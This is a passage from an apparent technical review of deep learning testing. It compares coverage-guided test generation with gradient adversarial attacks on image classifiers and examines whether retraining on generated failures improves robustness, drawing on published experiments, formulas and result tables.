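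More recent generators can do much better. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and diffusion models to edit existing pictures, and people found that 299 of 300 edited ImageNet pictures kept their label. For driving scenes, pedestrians were still present after editing in 11 of 13 cases (84.6%), which is a small sample. The 300 pictures were a random sample of everything the tool generated, whereas the studies above looked only at failures. A picture that has lost its label is more likely to be counted as a failure, so the share of bad pictures is higher among failures than in the full output. With only one bad picture in 300, this effect can't be large here.

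In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors confirmed 11 of 25 MNIST failures (44%) when the generator ran without restriction, and up to 80% when its latent vectors stayed closer to the average. With samples of 25, these percentages have wide margins of error, but the improvement is consistent with Riccio and Tonella's advice to constrain the latent values.

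Practice has changed more slowly than the tools. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the most common measure is still the number of error-revealing inputs found with a given amount of resources. Some studies now assess label preservation and realism separately. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people rate each one and can answer "unsure". *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a compromise that needs less human labelling. It combines several image-comparison scores and has a person label only selected cases, which improved average accuracy by at least 12.9% over the methods it was compared with.

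### Label changes inside the epsilon-ball

Attack researchers usually keep the changes small so that they don't have to check whether each failure is real. The right limit depends on the images. On MNIST, most pixels are close to black (0) or white (1), so an attacker who could change each pixel by up to $\epsilon = 0.5$ could turn every digit into the same grey square. Researchers have published defences for an $\epsilon$ of 0.4, which is not far below that.

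In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change which digit an image shows without leaving the epsilon-ball. Their program took a test digit, searched the training images of other classes for the closest match after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards that match as far as $\epsilon$ allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

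| Limit per pixel | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The ordinary digits serve as a control, which the house-number study lacked. All the assessors agreed on 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two, so general confusion about MNIST digits can't explain the changes.

Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a network that provably keeps the test set's label on at least 87% of MNIST digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer will stay the same even on images where the answer should change.

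Robust accuracy can therefore be wrong in two ways when an attack changes the digit in an image. It counts a network as failing if it gives the new digit, and as succeeding if it still gives the old one. Training for robustness made the second error more common. On the images with $\epsilon = 0.3$ where people had changed their answer, an undefended network agreed with the new answer 33% of the time, and one trained on PGD attacks never did.

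A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. If a measure always placed an image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any image by choosing the nearest example. This would already be a perfect classifier, so developers who had such a measure would not need to test the one they were building.

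Tramèr and colleagues deliberately looked for label changes, so their rates do not measure how many failures from an ordinary attack are false. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. This was the best result at the time. The classifier still got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to label them.

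Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the failures. In 39% of the invalid ones, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of another class. Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy:

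$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = 79.49\%$$

They also estimated that people would classify 90.46% of the whole attacked test set correctly, assuming they would get right all 7,371 images that the network got right. If that estimate is about correct, a network that classified images as people do would still appear to fail on nearly a tenth of the benchmark.

The study is limited because the three people belonged to the research team and some of the images were hard to begin with. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. People also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, although they did about 25% worse on the attacked ones. The attack therefore made the images harder for people, but it may not explain all 727.

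People have also checked images from attacks that don't use an epsilon-ball, but mostly for whether the changes are noticeable rather than whether the label is still correct. *SCOOTER* (2025) had 346 people rate images from six such attacks, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models, and found that none produced imperceptible changes. This undermines the claim that the changes go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the failures are false, because an image can look altered and still keep its label.

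The 28% probably doesn't apply to ordinary networks either. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on networks trained for robustness fooled people more easily than attacks on other networks. An undefended classifier can be fooled by a much smaller change, which is less likely to alter what a person sees. Riccio and Tonella had found the same pattern with DeepJanus, whose failures were more often invalid for a good digit classifier than for a poor one. As a network improves, its easy failures disappear, and the search has to change the image more before the network's answer changes.

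## Does coverage guidance find failures that gradient attacks miss?

Coverage is the main thing testers added to the attacker's search. The argument for it comes from ordinary software, and applying it to neural networks assumes that some failures occur only under particular patterns of neuron activity, so a search that never produces those patterns will miss them. Basic neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy to test this idea, so testers soon proposed finer measures.

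### Finer measures of coverage

The DeepGauge criteria of 2018 start from the range of values that each neuron produced on the training data. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides this range into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{m : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(x,n) \in S_m^n\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tests, $N$ the set of neurons, $\phi(x,n)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $S_m^n$ the $m$-th section of that neuron's range. Suppose a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 during training and $k$ is 5. Three tests with outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, or 40%. Each test reaches at most one section per neuron, so full coverage takes at least $k$ tests. Yan and colleagues set $k$ to 10, so ten images could in principle achieve full coverage. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya,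 Faghih and Pretschner (2026) set it to 1,500.

Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range:

$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2 \times |N|}$$

$U$ is the set of neurons that at least one test pushes above their training maximum, and $L$ is the set that at least one test pushes below their training minimum. For the neuron in the example, an output of 11 would cover one of its two outer regions. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only $U$. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.94) in the experiments of Yan and colleagues.

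Surprise adequacy compares a test's activations with those of the training images. Let $a(x)$ be the list of activations that input $x$ produces in a chosen layer. For the distance version, the tester finds $x_a$, the training image closest to $x$ among those that the network puts in the same class. The tester then finds $x_b$, the training image closest to $x_a$ among those in other classes, and calculates

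$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|a(x) - a(x_a)\|}{\|a(x_a) - a(x_b)\|}$$

If the new image is 3 units from the nearest training image of the same class, and that training image is 6 units from the nearest image of another class, the score is 0.5. A high score means the input is unfamiliar relative to the usual distance between classes. The likelihood version uses $-\log \hat{f}(x)$, where $\hat{f}$ estimates the density of the training activations around $a(x)$.

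A tester can turn either score into a coverage measure by setting an upper limit, dividing the scores below it into buckets, and counting the buckets that contain at least one test. Yan and colleagues used 1,000 buckets up to a distance score of 5, so a test with a score of 0.5 falls in the 100th bucket. Each test has only one score, so full coverage needs at least 1,000 tests.

### Where the failures lie

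A finer coverage measure helps only if it separates regions with failures from regions without them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that it does not. In a preliminary exploration, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found failures because they searched for errors, and that high coverage had little to do with it. DeepXplore and DLFuzz fit this explanation because both search with gradients.

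If almost every region contains adversarial examples, reaching a new region hardly changes the chance of finding one. Visiting a region once is also a poor test of it, because the same region can also hold correctly classified images. Natural errors, by contrast, are so rare that most newly reached regions contain none. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) summarise this argument in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* by saying that coverage criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural mistakes. They also report that Li and colleagues found no correlation between the number of misclassified natural images in a test set and its coverage.

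Yan and colleagues modified a gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched for an error. It still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all eight networks. They don't report how much coverage still changed, so it is unclear how strong the restriction was. But an attacker evidently doesn't need new coverage to find errors. Ordinary programs can also fail on lines that earlier tests have run, but a tester can seldom find such a failure from almost every starting input.

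This result doesn't settle whether other failures need new coverage, but it does limit what coverage guidance could add on these networks. If an attack already causes an error on nearly every seed, a guided search in the same perturbation set could cause errors on very few additional seeds. On the rest, it could only find different failures.

Attacks also raise coverage, although they aren't designed to. Yan and colleagues added PGD images to a test set ten at a time, and five of the six coverage scores they plotted rose quickly before levelling off. The sixth counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons in each layer. It kept rising almost in proportion to the number of images, and rose about as fast when they added the unaltered seeds, so it measured little more than the number of tests.

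In the person-detection experiments, Pavlitskaya and colleagues measured higher neuron coverage on attacked images than on ordinary ones. This weakens Pei and colleagues' 2017 criticism that adversarial inputs exercise too little of a network, although the two studies used different networks and attacks.

### A coverage term inside an attack

The cleanest way to see what coverage adds is to put it into an attack and leave the rest alone. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* for both PGD and the C&W attack. Their version of C&W looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

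$$c \cdot L\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_{l} \mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta), U\big)$$

The $L$ term is low when the network $h$ gets the altered image wrong, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. These two terms make up the ordinary attack, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The added term measures how far the activations in layer $l$ are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every neuron is equally active. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives more weight to activating neurons that would otherwise be less active.

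Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, with every class equally represented among the seeds. They used four digit classifiers, two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and two steering networks, whose angles they sorted into 25 intervals so that they could count errors. As they increased the weight on the coverage term, the average attack success rate fell:

| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
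|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of the suites. Besides attack success, they measured how natural the images were and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. For naturalness they used two standard scores for generated images, which rely on another network's reading of the images and not on human judgment. For the spread they used an index from ecology called Pielou's evenness:

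$$J = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ the share of images that the network assigns to class $i$. It equals 1 when every class receives the same share and 0 when one class receives everything. Each property gave 64 correlations, across networks, attacks and settings. Harel-Canada and colleagues called a correlation strong from 0.7 upwards.

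| Property | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. Their correlations do not support so strong a claim about defects. With a threshold of 0.2 and the PGD attack, the correlation between coverage and attack success was +0.52 for one CIFAR-10 network and −0.52 for one digit network, and the average over all eight networks was −0.08. Coverage was therefore not a useful guide to attack success in general, but it was not consistently harmful either. They also say their result concerns correlation, not causation.

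The fall from 65% to 35% is more direct evidence, but it can be explained simply by the fact that an attack with two objectives usually does worse on each than an attack with one. A control with an irrelevant second objective would show how much of the fall is due to coverage in particular.

The added term also pushes every image towards equal activity in all the neurons of a layer, although coverage only requires at least one image in the whole suite to activate each neuron. Images that all produce flat activations resemble one another, which may be part of the reason the answers did not become more varied. For one steering network, the term even lowered coverage at a threshold of 0.75, by an average of 16%. A term that rewarded only newly activated neurons might do less harm.

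The attacks were also fairly weak to begin with. PGD succeeded on nearly every seed in the comparison by Yan and colleagues, while the 65% here is an average over two attacks, several limits on how much the input could change, and the steering networks. An average success rate also can't show whether the coverage term ever caused an error on a seed where the plain attack had failed. That question matters most for coverage guidance, and a seed-by-seed comparison of the suites could have answered it.

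### Coverage and the quality of the network

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether coverage correlates with robustness. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and C&W. They then retrained each network separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave them 100 networks in all. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

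They measured robustness in two ways, neither of which is an attack. The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the smallest change to an input that would cause an error. The Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. For simple networks, they calculated it by multiplying the constants of the layers.

Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation, between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10, was weak.

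This comparison doesn't match the way testers use coverage. Dong and colleagues ran the same test set through different networks, so they learned whether networks with high coverage are robust. In ordinary software, a tester compares different test sets for the same program, and high coverage means that the testing was thorough, not that the program has no faults.

For each retrained network, Dong and colleagues also compared the rise in coverage from the added attack images with the gain in robustness. They found no correlation, except a negative one between one criterion and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. However, the images came from attacks that ignored coverage, so the comparison did not test coverage-guided search.

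Yan and colleagues generated a large pool of adversarial examples, picked the 250 that raised coverage most, and added them to the training set. They repeated this until they had eleven nested training sets, the largest with 2,500 added images. Then they retrained the network on each set and scored its robustness on eleven measures, such as the misclassification ratio and the network's confidence in its wrong answers. Coverage rose from set to set, but none of the eleven measures improved steadily. Across all the networks, no correlation between a coverage score and a robustness measure was larger than 0.4 in either direction.

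Steady improvement is a demanding standard, because retraining is partly random and one unlucky run can break a rising trend. There was also little new data. For MNIST, 2,500 images are about 4% of the 60,000-image training set, which may be too few to make much difference whatever their coverage. The larger sets had both more images and more coverage, so even a clear improvement would not have shown which was responsible.

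Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same result, then designed a better experiment. They split the training data into parts and applied DeepHunter's random transformations to one part at a time. From the images that the current network got wrong, they kept those that raised coverage, retrained the network on them, and repeated the process on the next part with the retrained network. In a parallel run, they kept only the failures that did not raise coverage. Both runs therefore used images that the current network got wrong, produced by the same transformations.

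If coverage selects more informative failures, the first run should have produced better networks. Its networks were not significantly better on any of eleven measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. This doesn't prove that the two kinds of failure are equally useful. Yang and colleagues report no effect sizes, so a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed. Still, this is the most relevant of the retraining experiments because it separates the effect of coverage from the effect of adding more failures.

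Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a similar comparison with an object detector, YOLOv3, which they used to draw boxes around people in crowded scenes. They altered images with ordinary changes, such as brightness and cropping, and with Daedalus, an attack on object detectors. A detector can be partly right, so they counted an altered image as a failure when the network's precision score fell below a chosen fraction of its score on the original. In some runs they also required the altered image to have higher coverage than the original, measured by basic neuron coverage, boundary coverage or strong neuron activation coverage. Retraining on the failures improved the detector, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

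### Variety and newer criteria

A guided search may still find more varied failures than an attack. The evenness scores reported by Harel-Canada and colleagues are evidence against this, but they measure only the variety of the network's answers, and they come from an attack whose extra term may have made the images more alike.

A direct test would run PGD and a coverage-guided search from the same seeds in the same perturbation set, then compare the failures each one finds, perhaps by clustering them as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do. The best network to test would be one trained to resist attacks, because PGD finds no error from many of the seeds, and the guided search could find errors that PGD missed.

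Xie and colleagues accept much of the criticism and blame the older criteria. In their view, a neuron's output is too loosely related to the network's decision, so they built a measure around the neurons that contribute most to it. They use a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the network's score for the chosen class and divides it among the neurons, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The relevances $R_i$ in each layer $l$ add up to the same score:

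$$g_f(x) = \sum_{i \in l} R_i^{l}$$

The neurons with the highest relevance in each layer form an input's decision path. Xie and colleagues extract these paths for all the training images, group similar paths within each class, and merge each group into a single path. They measure coverage by how the paths of new tests differ from the merged paths, either in which neurons they contain or in how active those neurons are.

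The network's predictions seem to depend on these paths. When Xie and colleagues blocked the neurons on them, 98.9% of predictions changed on average. The new scores also distinguished test sets of equal size with different numbers of natural errors, which Li and colleagues had found the older criteria could not do. Decision paths are therefore a better measure of a finished test set than the older criteria, but this doesn't show that a search guided by them would find failures that PGD misses. A score can be higher for sets with more errors and still be a poor guide to finding new ones.

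Neural Coverage (NLC), another newer criterion, accounts for how a network's activations are distributed. According to critical reviews cited by Vekariya and colleagues, its value may fall as tests are added and can change substantially with the order of the data. Either property would make NLC awkward for guiding a fuzzer, which has to decide after each new image whether coverage has gone up.

Coverage guidance has succeeded most clearly in Odena and Goodfellow's search for a planted numerical error, where a gradient attack had no gradient to follow. Their coverage measure resembled surprise adequacy. In most tests of image classifiers, however, an attack does have a gradient to follow.

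### Guidance by loss, and the choice of seeds

Some recent fuzzers keep the guidance but replace coverage with something closer to what an attacker uses. Dai, Mo and colleagues, in *TWINFUZZ*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, start from images made by standard attacks and alter them further to raise

$$\lambda \cdot \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\|_2 + \beta H(\hat{Y}) + L_{CE}(\theta; x, y)$$

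The three terms are the steepness of the network's output, the entropy $H$ of its predictions, and the ordinary classification loss. PGD also maximizes the classification loss, so TwinFuzz is largely a gradient attack with additions. Dai and colleagues found that removing the entropy and loss terms together lowered robust accuracy after retraining by 15 to 17 percentage points. Because they removed both at once, the result does not show how much the entropy term contributed beyond the loss term.

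The TwinFuzz paper compares its tool with tools guided by neuron coverage on eleven pairs of network and dataset. Each network had already had some adversarial training, and each tool supplied new images equal to 10% of the training set for further training. Before this extra training, the networks had an average robust accuracy of 48.1% against BIM, an attack that repeats FGSM in small steps much as PGD does. Accuracy fell to 24.3% with DeepXplore's images, 27.6% with DLFuzz's and 41.5% with those of ADAPT, a later coverage-guided tool. It rose to 66.3% with TwinFuzz's images. The pattern was the same against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, except that ADAPT's images raised accuracy from 28.6% to 34.8%.

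Dai and colleagues take the losses as evidence that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide. Another possible explanation is that further training on unsuitable images undid some of the adversarial training. A training run with randomly altered images would have separated the two explanations. They also did not test the networks with AutoAttack, so the absolute figures may be too high for all the tools.

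In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya and colleagues test which kind of guidance is worth its overhead. They ran a modified DeepHunter on all 84 combinations of seven coverage criteria, three rules for choosing seeds and four image datasets. The transformations included fog, rain and blur, with no epsilon-ball or similar limit on how much an image could change. One simple criterion, latent space class dispersion, measures how far an image's activations in a late layer are from the average for its correct class. The fuzzer keeps an altered image if its activations are further from that average than those of the image it came from.

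Each criterion reached similar coverage whichever one the fuzzer followed. Following a criterion was not even a good way to raise coverage on that criterion. The table compares the neuron coverage of the failures found when the fuzzer followed neuron coverage with the highest neuron coverage reached when it followed any of the other six criteria.

| Data | Guided by neuron coverage | Best of the other criteria |
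|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| House numbers | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| Traffic signs | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 66.2% |

On MNIST and traffic signs, guiding the fuzzer by any of the other six criteria raised neuron coverage more than guiding it by neuron coverage itself. This is probably because neuron coverage soon stops rising, so the fuzzer stops keeping new images, as in the DeepHunter run that stalled after 24 batches. With class dispersion, the fuzzer can keep saving images that are each slightly more unusual than the last. The sets of failures may also have differed in size, and larger sets tend to cover more.

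With class dispersion, a run took about two hours on average, but k-multisection coverage took more than two days because the fuzzer had to track 1,500 sections for every neuron. Vekariya and colleagues therefore recommend the faster criteria.

The rule for choosing seeds affected the results more than the coverage criterion did. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of seeds that led to at least one failure, which is the same as an attack success rate. TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recent images, averaged 7.0%, and DeepHunter's, which favours images it has seldom used, averaged 64.6%. Their own rule, which stops using a seed once the fuzzer has altered it and its descendants about 100 times, averaged 77.6%. It reached 99.4% on CIFAR-100 but only 48.8% on images of house numbers, where it barely improved on DeepHunter's rule.

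An attacker gets this benefit automatically, because PGD gives every seed its own search. A fuzzer shares one budget among all its seeds, and coverage feedback can concentrate it on a few of them, so much of the gain in *FuzzInsight* comes from correcting a side effect of guided search. All 84 combinations used some coverage criterion, and Vekariya and colleagues ran neither a gradient attack nor a fuzzer that kept images at random. A tester can use their results to see which guidance needs the least computation, but not whether the same budget would have found as many failures without guidance.

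## Does retraining on generated failures help beyond the transformations used?

Testers repair a network by retraining it on the failures they find, and early papers reported large benefits. Yan and colleagues quote two of these results. The DeepXplore paper reports that retraining on the tool's images improves accuracy by up to 3%, and the surprise adequacy paper reports that retraining guided by its score improves accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%.

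Neither figure shows whether a network retrained on rotated pictures also handles faint noise better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobOT* that the DeepXplore evaluation measured accuracy on a validation set, not robustness. The surprise adequacy figure does concern altered images, but a network can improve on one attack's images without becoming more robust to anything else.

### What a sound experiment needs

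After fixing an ordinary program, a developer reruns the test that failed. In *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain that this is misleading for a neural network, because the failing images were in the retraining data and the network may have memorised the answers.

A fair measure of the benefit therefore needs new images and a control. Let $A_k(f)$ be the accuracy of network $f$ on images altered by method $k$. Let $f_g$ be a network retrained on failures from generator $g$, and $f_b$ the same network after equally long training without those failures. The gain is

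$$G_{g \to k} = A_k(f_g) - A_k(f_b)$$

A positive gain means that retraining worked on one kind of change if $k$ and $g$ make the same kind, and that the benefit carried over to another kind if they don't. Many experiments use the original network in place of $f_b$, so the gain they measure also includes any improvement from the extra training alone.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, list ten ways in which such experiments go wrong, half of which concern retraining and its evaluation. Their advice, together with the need to test on unfamiliar changes, gives these requirements:

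- The researchers generate the retraining images from the training set and keep the test set for evaluation.
- A control network trains for the same number of additional epochs (passes through the data) on the original images.
- Another control uses plain data augmentation, such as random crops and rotations, because any source of varied images may help.
- Where the aim is robustness to attacks, a third control uses ordinary adversarial training.
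- The evaluation includes kinds of change that the retraining images did not contain.
- The attack used for evaluation is strong, such as AutoAttack, and the researchers run it afresh on each retrained network.

The last requirement follows from the definition of robust accuracy. The retrained network may correctly classify an attack image made for the original network, even if a new attack on the same seed would succeed immediately.

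### Retraining on DeepHunter's images and on PGD's

Yan and colleagues tested whether retraining on coverage-guided images helps against adversarial images, and the reverse. They retrained eight networks on images from coverage-guided testing, adversarially trained fresh copies with PGD, and tested every network on both kinds of image. In their design section they name DeepXplore and surprise adequacy as the source of the coverage-guided images, but in their results they refer to DeepHunter. The table shows the results for the three house-number networks, with the percentage-point change from the original network in brackets.

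| Network | Retrained with | Unaltered images | DeepHunter's images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | DeepHunter | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% |
| SADL-2 | DeepHunter | 91.6% (+3.8) | 77.7% (+5.9) | 0.1% |
| SADL-3 | DeepHunter | 94.3% (+1.7) | 84.5% (+5.1) | 1.1% |
| SADL-1 | PGD | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% |
| SADL-2 | PGD | 81.7% (−6.1) | 66.7% (−4.8) | 44.6% |
| SADL-3 | PGD | 87.7% (−4.9) | 74.1% (−5.2) | 50.6% |

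Retraining on DeepHunter's images gave almost no protection against PGD. This is the clearest result in the table, and the lack of a control hardly weakens it, because the networks' accuracy under attack stayed at or near zero.

The gains on DeepHunter's own images are harder to interpret because the same networks also improved on unaltered images, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They may have become better at classifying house numbers in general. Subtracting that improvement leaves 2.1 to 3.4 points specific to DeepHunter's changes. A control trained for equally long on the original data would have shown how much of the general improvement came from extra training.

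PGD training seems to have lowered the networks' accuracy on DeepHunter's images, but it also lowered their accuracy on unaltered images by about as much. A general fall in accuracy therefore explains the loss better than a new weakness to blur or rotation does.

On MNIST, PGD training raised the three networks' accuracy on DeepHunter's images by 0.2 to 3.4 points and lowered their accuracy on unaltered digits by 1 to 2 points. LeNet-1 gained more on DeepHunter's images from PGD training (3.4 points) than from retraining on those images (2.4 points). Yan and colleagues conclude that PGD training cannot improve accuracy on inputs from coverage-guided methods, which is too strong for these results. Adversarial training also worked poorly on these networks, which reached only 9.6% to 30.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89% for Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network. The LeNets are very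 small (LeNet-1 has 3,246 parameters), and Yan and colleagues say that adversarial training does not converge easily.

Retraining the CIFAR-10 networks on DeepHunter's images went badly. VGG-16 did not converge and ended with about 10% accuracy on all three kinds of image, the same as guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the size of DeepHunter's changes. The run still appears in their table as a gain of 8.8 points under PGD, because the original network's accuracy there was only 1.2%. A network that gives every image the same label gets a tenth of them right, and no attack can change its answer. ResNet-20 converged, but its accuracy fell by 16.4 points on unaltered images and rose by only 1.4 on DeepHunter's.

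After PGD training, the two CIFAR-10 networks lost about 5 points of accuracy on unaltered images but only 1.4 and 1.7 points on DeepHunter's images, so the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of image narrowed by more than 3 points. A developer who wants the highest accuracy on rotated or blurred images would still prefer the original networks.

### The replication

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on their 13 combinations of network and dataset. They applied DeepHunter to the training images, added everything it generated to the training set, and retrained each network. For comparison, they adversarially trained the networks with FGSM and PGD.

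Yang and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training does not repair the failures that DeepHunter finds. Accuracy on DeepHunter's images was significantly lower after training with the gradient methods than before ($p = 0.024$). Accuracy on unaltered images also fell significantly after retraining with either kind of method ($p = 0.002$). As with the house-number networks, this general fall may account for much of the fall on DeepHunter's images. They report p-values but not the sizes of the changes, so the two falls cannot be compared.

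They suspected that rotation and blurring might be the obstacle, since PGD does neither. To check, they tested the adversarially trained networks on images from their two restricted versions of DeepHunter, one limited to changes in pixel values and the other to blurring and movements. Adversarial training helped no more against the changes in pixel values than against blurring and movements. Two methods that both edit pixels can therefore produce failures that need different training, for reasons related to the size and pattern of the changes.

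Yang and colleagues also state that retraining on coverage-guided tests cannot repair the failures found by gradient methods. This agrees with the near-zero accuracy under PGD that Yan and colleagues measured, but the replication reports no separate test of the claim.

### More training as the explanation

Ghamizi and colleagues supplied the controls that the other two experiments lacked. They used six CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks with standard robustness scores. One had ordinary training and no defence, and the other five already had strong adversarial training. The researchers did not run complete test generators. They took the scores that the tools use and let each score choose training images:

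- Neuron coverage was set at a threshold of 0.5.
- Likelihood surprise is the likelihood version of surprise adequacy.
- DeepGini favours images on which the network spreads its confidence over several labels.
- First-order loss, the score behind RobOT, measures how far an attack still is from the highest loss it could reach.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned each network, which means training it further from its current state, for 40 epochs without adversarial training. They then tested it on 1,000 unaltered images, 1,000 images with common corruptions, and AutoAttack versions of the unaltered images with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. For the undefended network the accuracies were:

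| Further training | Unaltered | Common corruptions | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Original data only | 94.6% | 70.4% | 2.2% |
| Half the data replaced by PGD images | 93.0% | 73.9% | 3.1% |
| Automatic data augmentation | 93.9% | 67.2% | 1.2% |
| Chosen by neuron coverage | 93.7% | 62.9% | 1.4% |
| Chosen by likelihood surprise | 89.5% | 58.1% | 4.7% |
| Chosen by DeepGini | 93.1% | 62.3% | 1.5% |
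| Chosen by first-order loss | 12.3% | 10.3% | 3.6% |

Training guided by neuron coverage improved accuracy on corrupted images by 5.4 points, but the control, 40 more epochs on the original data, improved it by 12.9 points, which is 7.5 more. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the scores, because Ghamizi and colleagues describe replacing half of the training set with a selected tenth of that half, although they also say that augmentation gave all the networks the same amount of distinct data.

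Results for the other five networks were similar. On corrupted images, the best result for each came from more training on the original data, from PGD images or from automatic augmentation, though first-order loss tied for the best result on one network.

More training on ordinary images can also remove much of the robustness a network already has. The accuracy of one of the adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack fell from 59.5% to 6.6% after 40 epochs on the original data. This supports the alternative explanation that robust accuracy fell in the TwinFuzz comparison because further training undid some of the adversarial training.

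### Adversarial fine-tuning with and without a test score

In the other experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues added PGD images, made with ten steps and the usual limit of 8 levels, to the fine-tuning data. They compared ordinary adversarial fine-tuning with versions that used a score to choose the seeds for part of the data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The names of the five defended networks come from the researchers who built them.

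| Network | Before | No score | Neuron coverage | Likelihood surprise | DeepGini | First-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 36.6% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 54.2% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 57.8% | 50.4% | 44.7% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Rebuffi | 66.6% | 54.5% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 44.0% | 48.8% |
| Gowal70 | 66.1% | 64.8% | 63.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 5.1% |
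| Gowal28 | 63.4% | 62.2% | 57.0% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

Choosing seeds by neuron coverage did worse than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on all six networks. Ghamizi and colleagues write that adversarial training always gives the best improvement, but the table has two small exceptions, DeepGini on Gowal70 and likelihood surprise on Gowal28. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone can move an accuracy near 60% by about 3 points in either direction, and both exceptions are smaller than that. The 12.8-point gap on the undefended network is much too large for sampling error to explain.

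Even ordinary adversarial fine-tuning for 40 more epochs lowered the robust accuracy of four of the five defended networks, because their developers had used better training methods than the simple version in this experiment. A generator that looks useful on an undefended network may therefore not help a developer who starts from a good robust one.

The choice of attack also affects how robust the network appears. Under FGSM, it scored 68.9% after ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 67.9% with neuron coverage. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the two methods worked about equally well and that both made the network fairly robust.

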